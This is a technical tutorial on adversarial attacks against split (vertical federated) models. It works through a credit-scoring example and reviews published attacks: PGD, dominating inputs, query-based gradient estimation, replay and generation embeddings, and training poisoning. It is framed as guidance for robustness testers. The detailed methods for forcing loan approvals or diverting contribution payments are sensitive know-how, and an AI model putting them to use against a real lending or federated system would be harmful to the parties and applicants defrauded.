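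The result is a benchmark for every weaker attack. An attacker with less access can't reach any input that the whitebox attacker couldn't also reach under the same limits. If PGD flips 80% of decisions at some budget and a query attack flips 20%, the difference shows roughly how much protection comes from hiding the gradients. If the query attack had been the only test, the 20% could have meant a robust model or just too few queries. And if a blackbox attack does better than the whitebox one, the whitebox attack is probably faulty. (Decision trees give these methods no useful gradient, so the advice applies mainly to logistic regression and neural networks, which *When adversarial example attacks meet vertical federated learning* found to be much less robust than trees.)

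A simple way to check a gradient is to compare it with a measured change in the loss. In the credit model, raising A's first feature by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.005, from 0.901 to 0.896. If the loss changes but the computed gradient is zero, the software has probably lost the gradient at the cut. Small errors like this can overturn a result. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre.

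Another common check is to run the attack with an unlimited budget. On an undivided model, it should succeed on practically every record, and a lower rate suggests a fault in the attack. On a divided model where the attacker controls only A's features, no attack can succeed on some records, such as those of applicants for whom B contributes less than −0.10. A lower rate there doesn't necessarily mean the attack is faulty.

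The exchanges are the main overhead. *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* (Man, Bai and colleagues) addresses this overhead in adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples at every iteration to make the model more robust. The method separates the clients' bottom models from the rest of the network and uses delayed gradients, so a client can keep updating its input without waiting for a fresh *g*ₐ each time. The paper reports a speed-up of about 3 to 10 times with competitive robustness. *CE-VFAL* (Man, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps most of the passes on the client, and sends differences in loss to approximate the missing gradients. A tester can use such shortcuts for a quick look, but delayed gradients are inexact, so an attack that fails with them should be retried with fresh ones.

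### Too few steps, or only one start

A badly tuned attack makes a model look robust. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. The evidence on steps and starting points comes mostly from undivided image classifiers. With exact gradients, the search works the same way in a divided model, though it may need a different number of steps.

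*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises one defence's evaluation for using 10 iterations with a step size of ε/10. Such an attack can move each feature by at most ε, but a random start may be up to 2ε from the best point. In the credit model with ε = 0.3, each step would be 0.03. From a random start of (0.35, 0.75), ten steps take A to (0.65, 0.45), where the score is −0.185 and B appears to resist the attack. Five more steps would have taken A to (0.8, 0.3), where the model gives approval.

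More steps don't help an attack that starts in a flat region. With B's replacement top model and a budget of 0.4, PGD started from the applicant's real features gets a zero gradient at every step. A random start has a one in five chance of pushing A's number above 0.3, where the gradient is nonzero and leads to approval. The attack therefore succeeds 67% of the time with five random starts and 89% with ten. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that using at least ten random starts is effective.

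The same pattern appears in results from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) for a real network, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks. Raising PGD to 100 steps without restarts lowered its accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though part of that difference may be due to the sample, a subset of 1,000 images. A tester who raised only the number of steps would have concluded that the attack had converged.

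Testers usually increase the number of attack steps and restarts until the result stops changing. *MemLoss* (2025) uses 40 steps and 5 restarts on CIFAR-10, then raises each and finds only a nominal further drop in accuracy. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) finds little difference between 100 and 1,000 steps. It also warns that a model with random outputs is likely to reject even an unaltered image at least once after enough tries. If a party adds random noise to its embeddings, a tester who counts any success among many restarts will therefore overstate the attack, and should submit the unaltered record equally often for comparison.

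Even a stable result can overestimate robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) finds that most attacks do so despite many iterations, and argues against giving every image the same number. Some images resist even 2,000 iterations, so the paper gives them lower priority and uses more iterations on images an attack can still flip. This matters more when every iteration needs an exchange between companies. A tester can drop each record as soon as its decision flips, use most of the remaining exchanges on records whose margin is still shrinking, and try a few new starting points for those whose margin hasn't moved.

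## Inputs that fix the prediction whatever the other parties submit

A dominating input fixes the prediction for nearly every applicant. Once party A has found one, it can submit it for any record without seeing B's features, a gradient or the result. In a whitebox attack, A uses B's features for one applicant to find a change that works for that applicant, and has to search again for the next.

Pang and colleagues, who introduced these inputs, describe two ways A could benefit. First, A could control the outcome. In their example, a fintech company that scores borrowers jointly with a bank can force high credit scores for people whose bank records show a low income. Second, A could earn more money, because some federated systems pay each party according to how much its features contribute to the predictions. An input that makes B's features irrelevant shifts B's pay to A.

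### Two definitions that can disagree

The formal definition fixes A's input at *x*\* and lets B's input vary as it does in B's real data. With *f* for the score of the target label, *x*\* is dominating if

Var *f*(*x*\*, *x*_B) ≤ τ

for some small τ, where the variance runs over B's inputs. Since nobody has a complete view of those inputs, the experiments use the dominated share *r*(*x*\*) instead, with thresholds of 95% and 99%.

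In the credit model, suppose B's three features are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. B's contribution then averages 0.60 and ranges from −0.40 to 1.60. B lends when the two parties' contributions add up to at least 0.70.

| A's number | How A can send it | Share of B's inputs approved | Standard deviation of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Honest features (0.5, 0.6) | 50.0% | 0.087 |
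| 0.48 | Features such as (0.8, 0.32) | 84.2% | 0.084 |
| 0.80 | Best valid features (1, 0) | 98.1% | 0.078 |
| 1.10 | Altered embedding only | 100% | 0.070 |
| 6.00 | Altered embedding only | 100% | 0.001 |

The honest input gets approval half the time because B has to contribute at least 0.60, which is its average, and its contributions are spread evenly around that average. With (1, 0), the application is rejected only if B's contribution is below −0.10. If *v* is 1 minus B's third feature, this condition is *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ + 0.4*v* < 0.3, which describes a pyramid at one corner of the cube of possible inputs. The pyramid's edges along the axes are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, so its volume is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 6 = 0.019, and the other 98.1% of inputs lead to approval. A's best input therefore passes the 95% test, which requires A to contribute at least 0.684, but fails the 99% test, which requires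 0.857.

The values in the last column hardly change while this happens. At 1.10, A has fixed the decision for every applicant, yet the probability still varies about four-fifths as much as it did with honest features. The right definition depends on how the system uses its output. The dominated share is the right measure if the lender only approves or rejects, but B's features still matter at 1.10 if the lender also uses the probability to set the interest rate.

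Estimating the dominated share also requires enough records. An input with a true share of 90% will still fix the prediction on all of 20 randomly chosen records about 12% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the share is at least 95%, a tester needs 59 random records without a failure. To conclude with the same confidence that it is at least 99%, the tester needs 299.

### Why an unlimited party can dominate

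Pang and colleagues' existence proof relies on saturation. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so B's contribution hardly changes the probability once the score is far from zero. If A sends 6.00 in the credit model, the score lies between 4.9 and 6.9 and the probability between 0.993 and 0.999, whatever B submits.

The proof for logistic regression approximates B's data by a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves). The score is a weighted sum of features, so it also follows a mixture of Gaussians, and A's contribution shifts every Gaussian in that mixture by the same amount. As that contribution goes to minus infinity, the predicted probability goes to zero for all of B's inputs, and so does its variance. This requires A to have at least one nonzero weight and no limit on its input.

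For a split network, the paper proves the same result for a top model with a single layer followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In the proof, A can choose any embedding, rather than any features, and a bottom model may be unable to produce the embedding required. The proof also doesn't show that A can choose the label. When A pushes its contribution towards minus infinity, the target's score becomes zero for all of B's inputs. This meets the definition, which requires a constant score, but a score of zero doesn't make the target win. A large positive contribution can make it win, but a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the variance stays the same. To choose the label, A needs an embedding that raises the target's score above every other class's. One usually exists when the embedding is long and there are few classes, but this proof doesn't establish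 that.

If the parties hold different nodes of one decision tree, however, A can steer any record that reaches its nodes. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that A has no control over other records.

### What the bounded proof requires

Real features have limits, and an appendix to the paper extends the proof to an attacker who must stay within them. For logistic regression, let *K* be the number of Gaussians and *q* an upper limit on the average probability that A's permitted inputs can produce. The appendix derives

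Var < *q* − *q*²/*K*

and concludes that the variance stays within τ if *q* ≤ (*K* + √(*K*² − 4τ*K*)) / 2.

The plus sign appears to be an error. The expression *q* − *q*²/*K* is at most τ only when *q* lies below the smaller root, which has a minus sign, or above the larger one. With *K* = 1 and τ = 0.01, the roots are 0.010 and 0.990. The value *q* = 0.5 meets the printed condition but gives a bound of 0.25, which is 25 times τ. With two or more Gaussians and a small τ, the larger root is above 1, so every probability would meet the printed condition and every permitted input would count as dominating.

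With the sign corrected and the condition applied to a single input, the proof requires that A can push the average probability down to about τ or, by symmetry, up to about 1 − τ. Whether A can do so depends on the trained model. In the credit model, A's valid features can only move the average probability between 0.36 and 0.66, so the proof doesn't apply, and no valid input brings the standard deviation below 0.078. Yet A still passes the 95% test on labels. Since the proof doesn't determine whether a bounded party can dominate, a tester has to measure it.

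### The search

The algorithm starts from an ordinary input of A's and a small set *S* of B's inputs, 20 in most of the experiments. For each record in *S* it looks for a change δ that minimises

α · (saliency of B's features) + β · (loss for the target label).

The saliency measures how much B's features still affect the model's output. With more than two classes, the algorithm computes the variance across the entries of the output, which is high when one class stands out, and differentiates it with respect to each of B's features. (The formal definition instead uses the variance over B's inputs.) With two classes, the algorithm differentiates the single output score. The saliency is the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives.

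The search then runs as follows:

1. A sets its total change *V* to zero.
2. For the next record in *S*, A uses projected gradient descent to find the δ that most reduces the objective at its current input, *x*\* + *V*.
3. A adds a fraction of the previous step's δ to the new one. This momentum builds up changes that suit many records and cancels those that suit only one.
4. A adds the result to *V*.
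5. A repeats steps 2 to 4 through *S* until its input dominates more than the chosen share of B's inputs or the rounds run out.

In the whitebox version, A has the gradients of B's model. In the blackbox version, A estimates them from differences between joint predictions, with the help of the conspiring users.

The two terms of the objective can conflict. In the credit model, B's saliency is 2.0 · *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of repayment, and it peaks at *p* = 0.5. The rejected applicant starts at 0.406, so to get approval A has to raise *p* past 0.5, where B has the most influence. At the start, the target loss outweighs the saliency unless α is more than about 6.5 times β. With a larger α, the search would make B irrelevant by pushing the applicant further into rejection.

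To find out why 20 records are enough, Pang and colleagues computed the changes needed for different records of B's and found that most pointed in similar directions. Changes rebuilt from five shared directions dominated more than 80% of B's inputs on MNIST and close to all of them on CIFAR-10. The credit model has only one useful direction, because A should raise its first feature and lower its second whoever the applicant is. They warn that success would fall if *S* were heavily biased, for example if all its records had the same label.

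The paper runs the search with and without limits. It calls the unlimited version "random mutation", although the changes follow the same objective and aren't random. The bounded version adds a penalty on the length of δ and keeps each feature's total change within that feature's variance in A's normal data.

Variance is an awkward limit because it is in squared units. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.083. With that limit, A can raise its number from 0.10 to 0.208, which increases the share of B's inputs that lead to approval from 50% to only 60.7%. If A recorded the same features on a scale from 0 to 100, the variance would be 833 and would not limit A at all. The standard deviation scales with the features, from 0.289 on the first scale to 28.9 on the second, so A can raise the share to 83.9% on either scale. A tester who follows the paper should record how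 the parties scaled their features.

As printed, the algorithm can also produce an input outside the limit, because it checks that *V* + δ is within bounds before adding the momentum. A tester should apply the limit again after step 3.

Later papers keep the objective but measure success differently. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, by Liu and Jiang, keeps the target loss, the saliency term and the momentum, but runs the search on a stand-in model, with images from other sources in place of *S*. Liu and Jiang pair each altered input with B's features for the same sample and count how often the model returns the target, which is an ordinary ASR and doesn't test whether an input dominates. When they reran Pang and colleagues' attack without queries or real test data, it scored about 63% by this count. That figure isn't comparable with the original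 paper's success rates, which are the share of A's inputs that the search turns into dominating ones. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, applies the same objective to models that classify the nodes of a graph. The attacker alters its embedding directly, and the paper reports a success rate of 87.38%.

### How often inputs dominate without an attack

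If A's two features in the credit model are also independent and evenly spread, 1.7% of A's honest inputs produce a number of at least 0.684 and pass the 95% test without being altered.

Pang and colleagues measured this share on six datasets:

- NUS-WIDE contains web images, and A holds features of the image while B holds text features.
- Credit contains the payment records of 30,000 bank customers.
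- Vehicle contains measurements of vehicles in four categories.
- MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images that the researchers cut in half.
- VQA v2.0 contains questions about pictures, with the pictures on A's side and the questions on B's.

They also tried random inputs, drawn uniformly from the range of A's features, and ordinary adversarial examples made with FGSM. The last column below shows results for their own attack with exact gradients and bounded changes. Each figure is the share of A's inputs that pass the 95% test. On VQA v2.0, an image instead has to fix the answer to all of its questions, usually three to ten.

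| Dataset | Unaltered | Random | FGSM | Dominating-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% |
| Credit | 25.0% | 52.7% | 13.0% | 87.6% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 10.5% | 2.84% | 87.9% (or 74.8%) |
| MNIST | 0.87% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 34.5% |
| VQA v2.0 | 0.80% | 0.60% | 2.80% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63% | 0.00% | 1.78% | 98.9% |

The paper gives 87.9% for Vehicle on the 95% test in its main results, but 74.8% in its comparison with FGSM and random inputs. The main results list 74.8% for the 99% test, and the figures for the other datasets agree between the two sets of results, so the comparison probably took the Vehicle figure from the wrong column. With 87.9%, the attack's average over the six datasets would be 61.0% instead of the published 58.79%.

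On four of the datasets, almost no inputs dominate unless someone searches for them, but on Credit a quarter of the unaltered inputs and more than half of the random ones pass the test. The paper attributes this to the two-class task and the small sample, and calls such inputs false positives. Class balance probably matters too, because by the paper's count five-sixths of the customers belong to one class, so a model will often return that label whatever either party submits. On average, an unaltered input from A fixed the prediction for 82.40% of B's inputs. Random inputs may do better because they contain extreme values more often than real payment records do.

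An attacker could therefore dominate on Credit about half the time by submitting random numbers. The search adds only 35 percentage points to reach 87.6%. A tester can exclude inputs that dominated from the start by using the same correction as for the targeted success rate. If all of those inputs still dominated after the attack, it made (0.876 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 83% of the others dominate.

The comparison with FGSM shows that an ordinary adversarial example rarely dominates, but it doesn't show which part of the new method makes its inputs dominate more often. FGSM takes one step and uses one of B's records, whereas the search takes many steps over 20 records and also includes the saliency term. Running the search with α set to zero would show what that term adds.

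Some of A's altered MNIST inputs form what a person would read as a normal digit when joined to B's half of the image, but the model still returns the label that A chose.

### The effect on payments

None of the frameworks that Pang and colleagues tested has a module for calculating rewards, so they assumed that the parties split one unit per prediction in proportion to the saliency of their features. With honest inputs, the two parties earn about the same on most datasets. With dominating inputs made under the bounded version at the 95% threshold, A's share rises from 0.492 to 0.859 on NUS-WIDE, from 0.429 to 0.833 on MNIST and from 0.425 to 0.748 on CIFAR-10.

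These figures partly reflect the choice of payment rule. The attack minimises B's saliency, so it is best suited to exploiting a rule that pays by saliency.

The result for Credit is hard to reconcile with the rule. In a two-class logistic regression, each party's saliency is *p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of its absolute weights. That factor is the same for both parties, so it cancels out of their shares. In the credit model, A would earn 1.3 / 3.3 = 39% of every payment whatever it submitted. But on Credit, which uses this type of model, A's reported share rises from 0.457 to 0.856. The calculation must have differed from the formula given.

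On VQA v2.0, the attack raises A's share of the saliency only from 0.279 to 0.352. Pang and colleagues argue that gradients are a poor measure for text questions. They also replaced one party's input with other samples and checked whether the answer changed. By that measure, A's share rises from 0.511 to 1. This method is closer to the dominated share than saliency is, and it would also detect the attack in the credit model, where swapping B's features almost never changes the decision once A submits (1, 0).

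A real payment scheme might use neither rule. If it paid each party according to how much that party improved the model's accuracy, A could lose money by forcing wrong predictions. If a scheme rewards influence, B has the same motive as A to submit dominating inputs. When both did so on MNIST, the model predicted B's chosen label about 70% of the time and A's the rest of the time.

### Fuzzing for an in-house audit

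Pang and colleagues' testing tool for developers adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, so they can be altered further. This tool instead keeps A's inputs that reduce B's saliency score. B holds *S* on its own side and reports the score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The tool keeps a queue of A's inputs, starting with ordinary samples called seeds. It takes one from the queue, makes 20 altered versions, and tests each against the records in *S*. If the joint model returns the target label for every record, the tool records that version as a dominating input. If it doesn't, but B's saliency has fallen, the tool adds that version to the queue. The tool runs for at most 5,000 rounds.

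The tool alters A's input using a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction. It first computes a map for the seed paired with B's half of the same sample, and takes the predicted label as the target. It then adds noise to A's input and pairs it with B's other records one at a time. If the model still returns the target, the tool strengthens the parts of A's input that the new map highlights by adding 0.2 times the map. If the label changes, it weakens the parts that stand out in the new map but didn't in the original one.

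| Dataset | Seeds | Time | Found at 95% | Found at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 1,000 | 12 hours | 176 | 98 |
| Credit | 500 | 2 hours | 235 | 136 |
| Vehicle | 500 | 2 hours | 392 | 157 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 12 hours | 113 | 86 |
| VQA v2.0 | 1,000 | 12 hours | Not applicable | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 12 hours | 773 | 61 |

In the detailed procedure, the tool removes a seed once it has produced a dominating input, so each count is also the number of seeds that succeeded. At the 95% threshold, the share of seeds that succeeded ranges from 11% on MNIST to 78% on Vehicle. The Credit count again needs caution because some seeds may have dominated before the tool altered them. If the seeds resembled the rest of A's data, about 125 of the 500 would have passed the 95% test unaltered, which is over half of the 235 that the tool found. At 99%, where only 2.10% of unaltered inputs pass,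 about 10 seeds would have passed, compared with the 136 found. Testing every seed first and dropping those that already dominate would avoid this overcount.

A model may be unsafe even if the tool finds few dominating inputs. On MNIST, the gradient search turned 34.5% of A's inputs into dominating ones, about three times the tool's rate, although the two runs had different time limits and starting inputs. The gradient search is the stronger check when the parties can exchange exact gradients for a test.

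The tool also reveals information besides B's saliency. In the step-by-step protocol, the central coordinator sends both parties the joint outputs and gradients for the altered inputs, and sends A the success rate of each attempt. The parties should therefore agree in advance which records B will use, as in a whitebox test.

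## Blackbox attacks by querying the joint model

Party A can't obtain *g*ₐ, the gradient of the loss at its embedding, without the other parties' help. If it receives posteriors, it can estimate *g*ₐ by submitting slightly different embeddings for the same record and comparing the posteriors returned. Each submission is a query, and an attack is practical only if the system allows enough queries.

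### Finite differences

A finite difference measures a slope by taking a small step. A moves entry *i* of its embedding up by *u*, then down by *u*, and computes

*g*ᵢ ≈ [ℓ(*h*ₐ + *u e*ᵢ) − ℓ(*h*ₐ − *u e*ᵢ)] / 2*u*,

where *e*ᵢ is a vector with 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. The other parties' embeddings are the same in both queries, so A can treat them and the top model as one unknown function of its own embedding. Methods that minimise a function using only its values, without exact gradients, are known as zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO).

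The same method works on features. In the credit model, raising A's first feature from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the probability from 0.406 to 0.426, a slope of 0.194. The true slope at 0.5 is 0.193, which querying on both sides of 0.5 gives to three decimals.

A can do better by taking log-odds. The formula ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) undoes the logistic function and returns the score, which rose from −0.38 to −0.30 after the change. Dividing that rise of 0.08 by the step of 0.1 gives 0.8, exactly the feature's weight. Raising the second feature by 0.1 instead gives a probability of 0.394 and a score of −0.43, so its weight is −0.5, and A has found both weights with one honest query and two altered ones.

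A already knows these weights because it runs the bottom model, but an intruder who could only edit A's records would learn them this way. A learns more by varying the embedding it sends. If it sends 0.20 instead of 0.10, the log-odds rise by 0.10, which suggests that B adds A's number to the score with a weight of 1. A can then calculate that it must send 0.48 to get the applicant approved.

### Why deep top models are harder

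With several classes, A can still undo the last step of the calculation, because the logarithm of the ratio between two posteriors equals the difference between the two classes' raw scores. But in a deep top model, those scores are not a weighted sum of the entries of A's embedding, so a slope measured at one embedding holds only nearby and may change with B's embedding. A therefore has to measure the slope again after each move and for each record.

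The slope can also be too small to measure. If the model gives the target class a probability of 0.001, moving A's number by 0.01 changes that probability by only 0.00001. The log-odds still change by 0.01, so using them helps, but only if the system returns enough decimals. They don't help where the top model is flat. In the whitebox example, B's replacement top model adds nothing when A's number is 0.3 or less, so small steps around 0.10 leave the posterior unchanged.

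### Natural evolution strategies

Yao and colleagues estimate the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all the entries at once. The attacker draws *n* vectors of Gaussian noise δ₁, …, δₙ, adds each in turn to its current perturbation η, and queries the model. With *L* for the loss and σ for the size of the noise, the estimate is

∇*L*(η) ≈ (1 / σ*n*) Σⱼ δⱼ *L*(η + σδⱼ).

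The attacker then takes a step against the estimate and projects the result, as in PGD:

η ← clamp(η − λ∇*L*(η), −*B*, *B*), with *B* = β(*ub* − *lb*).

Here λ is the learning rate. The algorithm clamps the noisy queries too, so a detector that checks the size of each change would not flag them during the attacker's search.

Half of the noise vectors are the negatives of the other half. In the credit model, suppose A perturbs its number directly, σ is 0.1, and one noise value is 1. The loss for "lend" is 0.843 at 0.20 and 0.962 at 0.00. The query at 0.20 alone would give an estimate of 0.843 / 0.1 = 8.4, which has the wrong sign. Pairing it with the query at 0.00, where the noise value is −1, gives (0.843 − 0.962) / 0.2, or −0.594 before rounding the losses. This is the gradient that B sent A in the training example, so A can recover it with two queries even though B stopped sending gradients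 when training ended.

Other noise values give worse estimates. A pair at ±0.5 would give about a quarter of the true gradient and a pair at ±2 about four times as much, and only the average over many pairs is right. In a long embedding, each query also mixes the effects of all the entries. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is about

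1 / √(1 + (*d* + 1)/*k*)

for *d* entries and *k* pairs. With 50 pairs, it is 0.86 for 16 entries and 0.30 for 512.

Larger noise can move the search out of a flat region. With B's replacement top model and σ = 0.2, about 16% of the noisy queries around 0.10 land above 0.3, where the loss falls, so the estimate leads A to raise its number. A finite difference with a step above 0.2 would also detect this drop.

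### Counting queries

An attacker who can make *Q* queries per record and uses *n* noise samples per estimate can update its perturbation at most *Q*/*n* times. Yao and colleagues set *Q* to 2,000, which allows 20 updates if *n* is 100. The best method depends on the length of the embedding. Qiu and colleagues' bottom models produce embeddings with 16 entries, while Yao and colleagues use 512 entries per party for film reviews.

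| How the attacker spends 2,000 queries | 16 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|
| One entry at a time, two queries per move | About 62 moves per entry | About 2 moves per entry |
| Full gradient by finite differences | 62 updates | 1 update |
| NES with *n* = 100 | 20 updates | 20 updates |

An attacker who controls two of the 512-entry embeddings would need 2,048 queries for one full finite-difference gradient, more than the query budget. NES can still make 20 updates, but their directions are less accurate.

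Each update takes *n* + 1 queries, because Yao and colleagues' algorithm submits the current perturbation before each estimate to check whether it already works. When *n* is 100, an update takes 101 queries, so a strict limit of 2,000 queries allows 19 updates. The algorithm doesn't test the result of its last update, so a tester needs one more query to check it.

The attack can query the joint model up to 2,000 times per record, so attacking 1,000 records could take two million joint predictions, or about 28 hours at 50 milliseconds each. The total may be lower because the algorithm stops once it has changed a record's prediction. With this budget, the attack reached targeted success rates of 38% to 99% across six datasets, depending partly on which parties' channels the attacker corrupts.

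### Rounded posteriors and labels only

Rounding makes small steps useless. If the credit model rounded its probabilities to two decimals, a change of 0.01 in A's first feature would leave the output at 0.41, and A would estimate a weight of zero. With steps of 0.1, the probabilities for the two features become 0.43 and 0.39, and the estimated weights are 0.82 and −0.83 instead of 0.8 and −0.5. FGSM uses only the signs, which are correct, but A would overestimate the effect of its second feature.

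Larger steps reduce the error from rounding. Raising the first feature to 1 and, in a separate query, lowering the second to 0 gives estimates of 0.73 and −0.47. Rounding to a unit of *w* can shift a two-sided estimate of the probability's slope by up to *w*/(2*u*), where *u* is the step size, so an attacker can offset coarser rounding with a larger step. In a deep model, however, the slope measured over a large step may differ from the slope at the starting point.

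If the system returns only labels, every query near a rejected applicant returns "rejected", so finite differences and NES estimate a gradient of zero. A can still search for the point where the label flips. Suppose it sends 1.10 and gets an approval. If it then keeps halving the interval between the highest rejected number and the lowest approved one, seven more queries locate the threshold of 0.48 to within 0.01. Hiding the posterior therefore does little to protect an embedding with a single entry. With 16 entries, halving works only along one chosen direction at a time, and A first has to find a direction that leads to the target class. Tan and colleagues' label-only attacker uses the labels to train a surrogate model instead.

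### The replay attack

Qiu and colleagues describe two ways for a passive party that sees the model's posteriors to prepare an embedding it can use on many records. One is the replay attack, in which the attacker watches the posteriors for ordinary records and stores its own embeddings for those that the model assigns to the target class with high confidence (above 0.9, for example). It later sends a stored embedding in place of the current record's embedding. Because the stored embedding comes from a real record, a check on whether the data is authentic may not catch it.

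The weakness is that the joint confidence may come from the other party. Suppose A has seen two approved applicants in the credit model:

| | A's number | B's contribution | Probability | Our rejected applicant's score with A's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.15 | 1.30 | 0.68 | −0.33 |
| Second applicant | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The replay attack would select 0.15, the number from the applicant with the higher probability, and B would still reject the new applicant. With the other number, 0.60, B would have accepted the applicant. A tester should therefore try several stored embeddings on other records before choosing one.

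Qiu and colleagues compare replay with a cruder "scale attack", which takes the embedding of a random sample from the target class and multiplies it by a factor such as 10. In the credit model, this turns 0.15 into 1.5, enough to get any applicant approved, but it makes a negative number more negative. Replay was more stable than scaling on two-class tasks, but scaling did better when there were more classes. They suggest that with more classes, features that matter for one class may also matter for another, so a replayed embedding can push the sample into the wrong class.

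### The generation attack

The generation attack searches for an embedding that may not belong to any real record. Its loss is the gap between the highest probability of any other class and the probability of the target class *t*:

ℓ(*v*) = maxᵢ≠ₜ *F*(*v*)ᵢ − *F*(*v*)ₜ,

where *v* is the attacker's embedding and *F* returns the posterior. The loss is negative once the target class wins. The search runs as follows:

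1. The attacker collects a set of records that the model assigns to the source class with high confidence.
2. It sets *v* to zero. A random start might already resemble some class and interfere with the search.
3. It picks a random record from the set and a random entry of *v*.
4. It submits *v* for that record twice, with the entry raised by 0.01 and lowered by 0.01, and calculates the slope.
5. It subtracts the slope from the entry.
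6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then stores *v* for use on other records of the source class.

Qiu and colleagues allow 300 steps by default, which is 600 queries. With 16 entries, each entry moves about 19 times on average.

Many of the slopes are very small, probably in part because the model's probabilities for the chosen records are all close to 0 or 1 and barely respond to a small change. The attack scales these slopes up to about 0.1. This keeps the search moving, but an entry that has little effect can get almost as large a step as one that has a large effect. A loss based on log-probabilities would preserve more of the difference between entries if the posteriors have enough decimals.

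This attack places no limit on *v*, unlike Yao and colleagues' attack. It also has to find one embedding for a whole class, whereas theirs searches for a new one for each record. The two attacks' success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

### Poisoning the training

If the top model gives the attacker's embedding little weight, even a well-optimised *v* may not flip the prediction. To address this, Qiu and colleagues have the attacker interfere during training. The attacker generates one vector of Gaussian noise, *r*, and adds it to its embeddings for some training samples that it knows belong to the target class. It needs no control over the labels. Because *r* keeps appearing with that class, the top model learns to associate the two and becomes more sensitive to the attacker's embedding.

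The experiments add *r* to 1% of the target class (50 images for CIFAR-10) after the fifth of ten passes through the training data. At prediction time, the generation attack starts its search from *r* instead of zero, and the replay attack adds *r* to candidate embeddings before choosing among them.

In the credit model, poisoning might double the weight that B's top model gives to A's number. A would then need to send 0.24 instead of 0.48 to get the applicant approved, so it would have to raise its number by 0.14 instead of 0.38.

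The noise *r* alone is usually too weak to work as a backdoor. When the attacker held 30% of the CIFAR-10 features, adding *r* at prediction time succeeded almost 0% of the time with 1% of the class poisoned and just over 10% of the time with 9% poisoned. But on the advertising dataset CRITEO and the film review dataset IMDB, *r* alone often succeeded when the attacker held more than half of the features. Testing *r* alone is therefore a useful baseline, because the search may contribute little to the full attack's high success rate on such a model.

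### Results by dataset

Qiu and colleagues have no standard split of the features. They vary the attacker's share from 10% to 90% in a two-party system and average the success rate over ten prepared embeddings. An even split makes the datasets easiest to compare. Without poisoning, the generation attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BANK | Bankrupt or solvent companies | Nearly 99% at an even split |
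| CRITEO | Whether a user clicks on an advert | Nearly 99% at an even split |
| IMDB | Negative or positive film reviews | Nearly 99% at an even split |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in ten classes | Nearly 60% at an even split |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Considerable success only above half of the features |
| FER | Facial expressions | 99% only with 90% of the features |

The two-class tasks were the easiest to attack. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how they divided the data. A company's attributes stay whole when they are split between two parties, but cutting a digit in half leaves neither party with a complete object. The number of classes may also explain the difference, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. The FER model is right only about 60% of the time on honest inputs, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that this also lowers the attack's success, since even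 real data often fails to produce the intended class.

Poisoning raised the generation attack's success on CIFAR-10 from nearly 60% to over 90% at the even split, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. The gap between the two attacks was wider in a test on Android apps, where one party held the text descriptions and the other a table of permissions. With poisoning, the party that held the text succeeded 22.05% of the time using replay and 100% using generation. The descriptions contributed little to the honest predictions, so few real embeddings were strong enough to replay, but the generation attack's search could build a strong enough embedding.

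### When 600 queries are too few

A query attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search stopped too early. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models with Adversarial Embedding*, an earlier version of the same work, tested this by running the generation attack for 300 and then 3,000 steps. The attacker held 10% of the CIFAR-10 features and tried to turn each of the other nine classes into "automobile". The attacker had apparently poisoned the training as well, and these are the rates for searches that started from zero instead of from *r*:

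| Source class | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Ship | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Frog | 63.7% | 93.9% |
| Airplane | 23.4% | 88.8% |
| Horse | 17.6% | 96.9% |
| Deer | 1.7% | 72.7% |
| Bird | 0.7% | 99.1% |
| Dog | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Cat | 0.2% | 97.7% |

With the smaller step budget, the model seems to resist almost all attacks on cats, dogs and birds. It loses nearly all of that resistance when the attack runs for ten times as many steps. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns to separate vehicles from animals before it learns finer distinctions, so a truck is closer to an automobile than a cat is. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but not those for frogs.

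These results also cast doubt on a conclusion in the later version, where success on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 500 steps. Qiu and colleagues thought the attacker probably lacked enough features to do better, but they tested no more than 600 steps. The earlier attacker did much better with a third of the features, though poisoning may have helped it.

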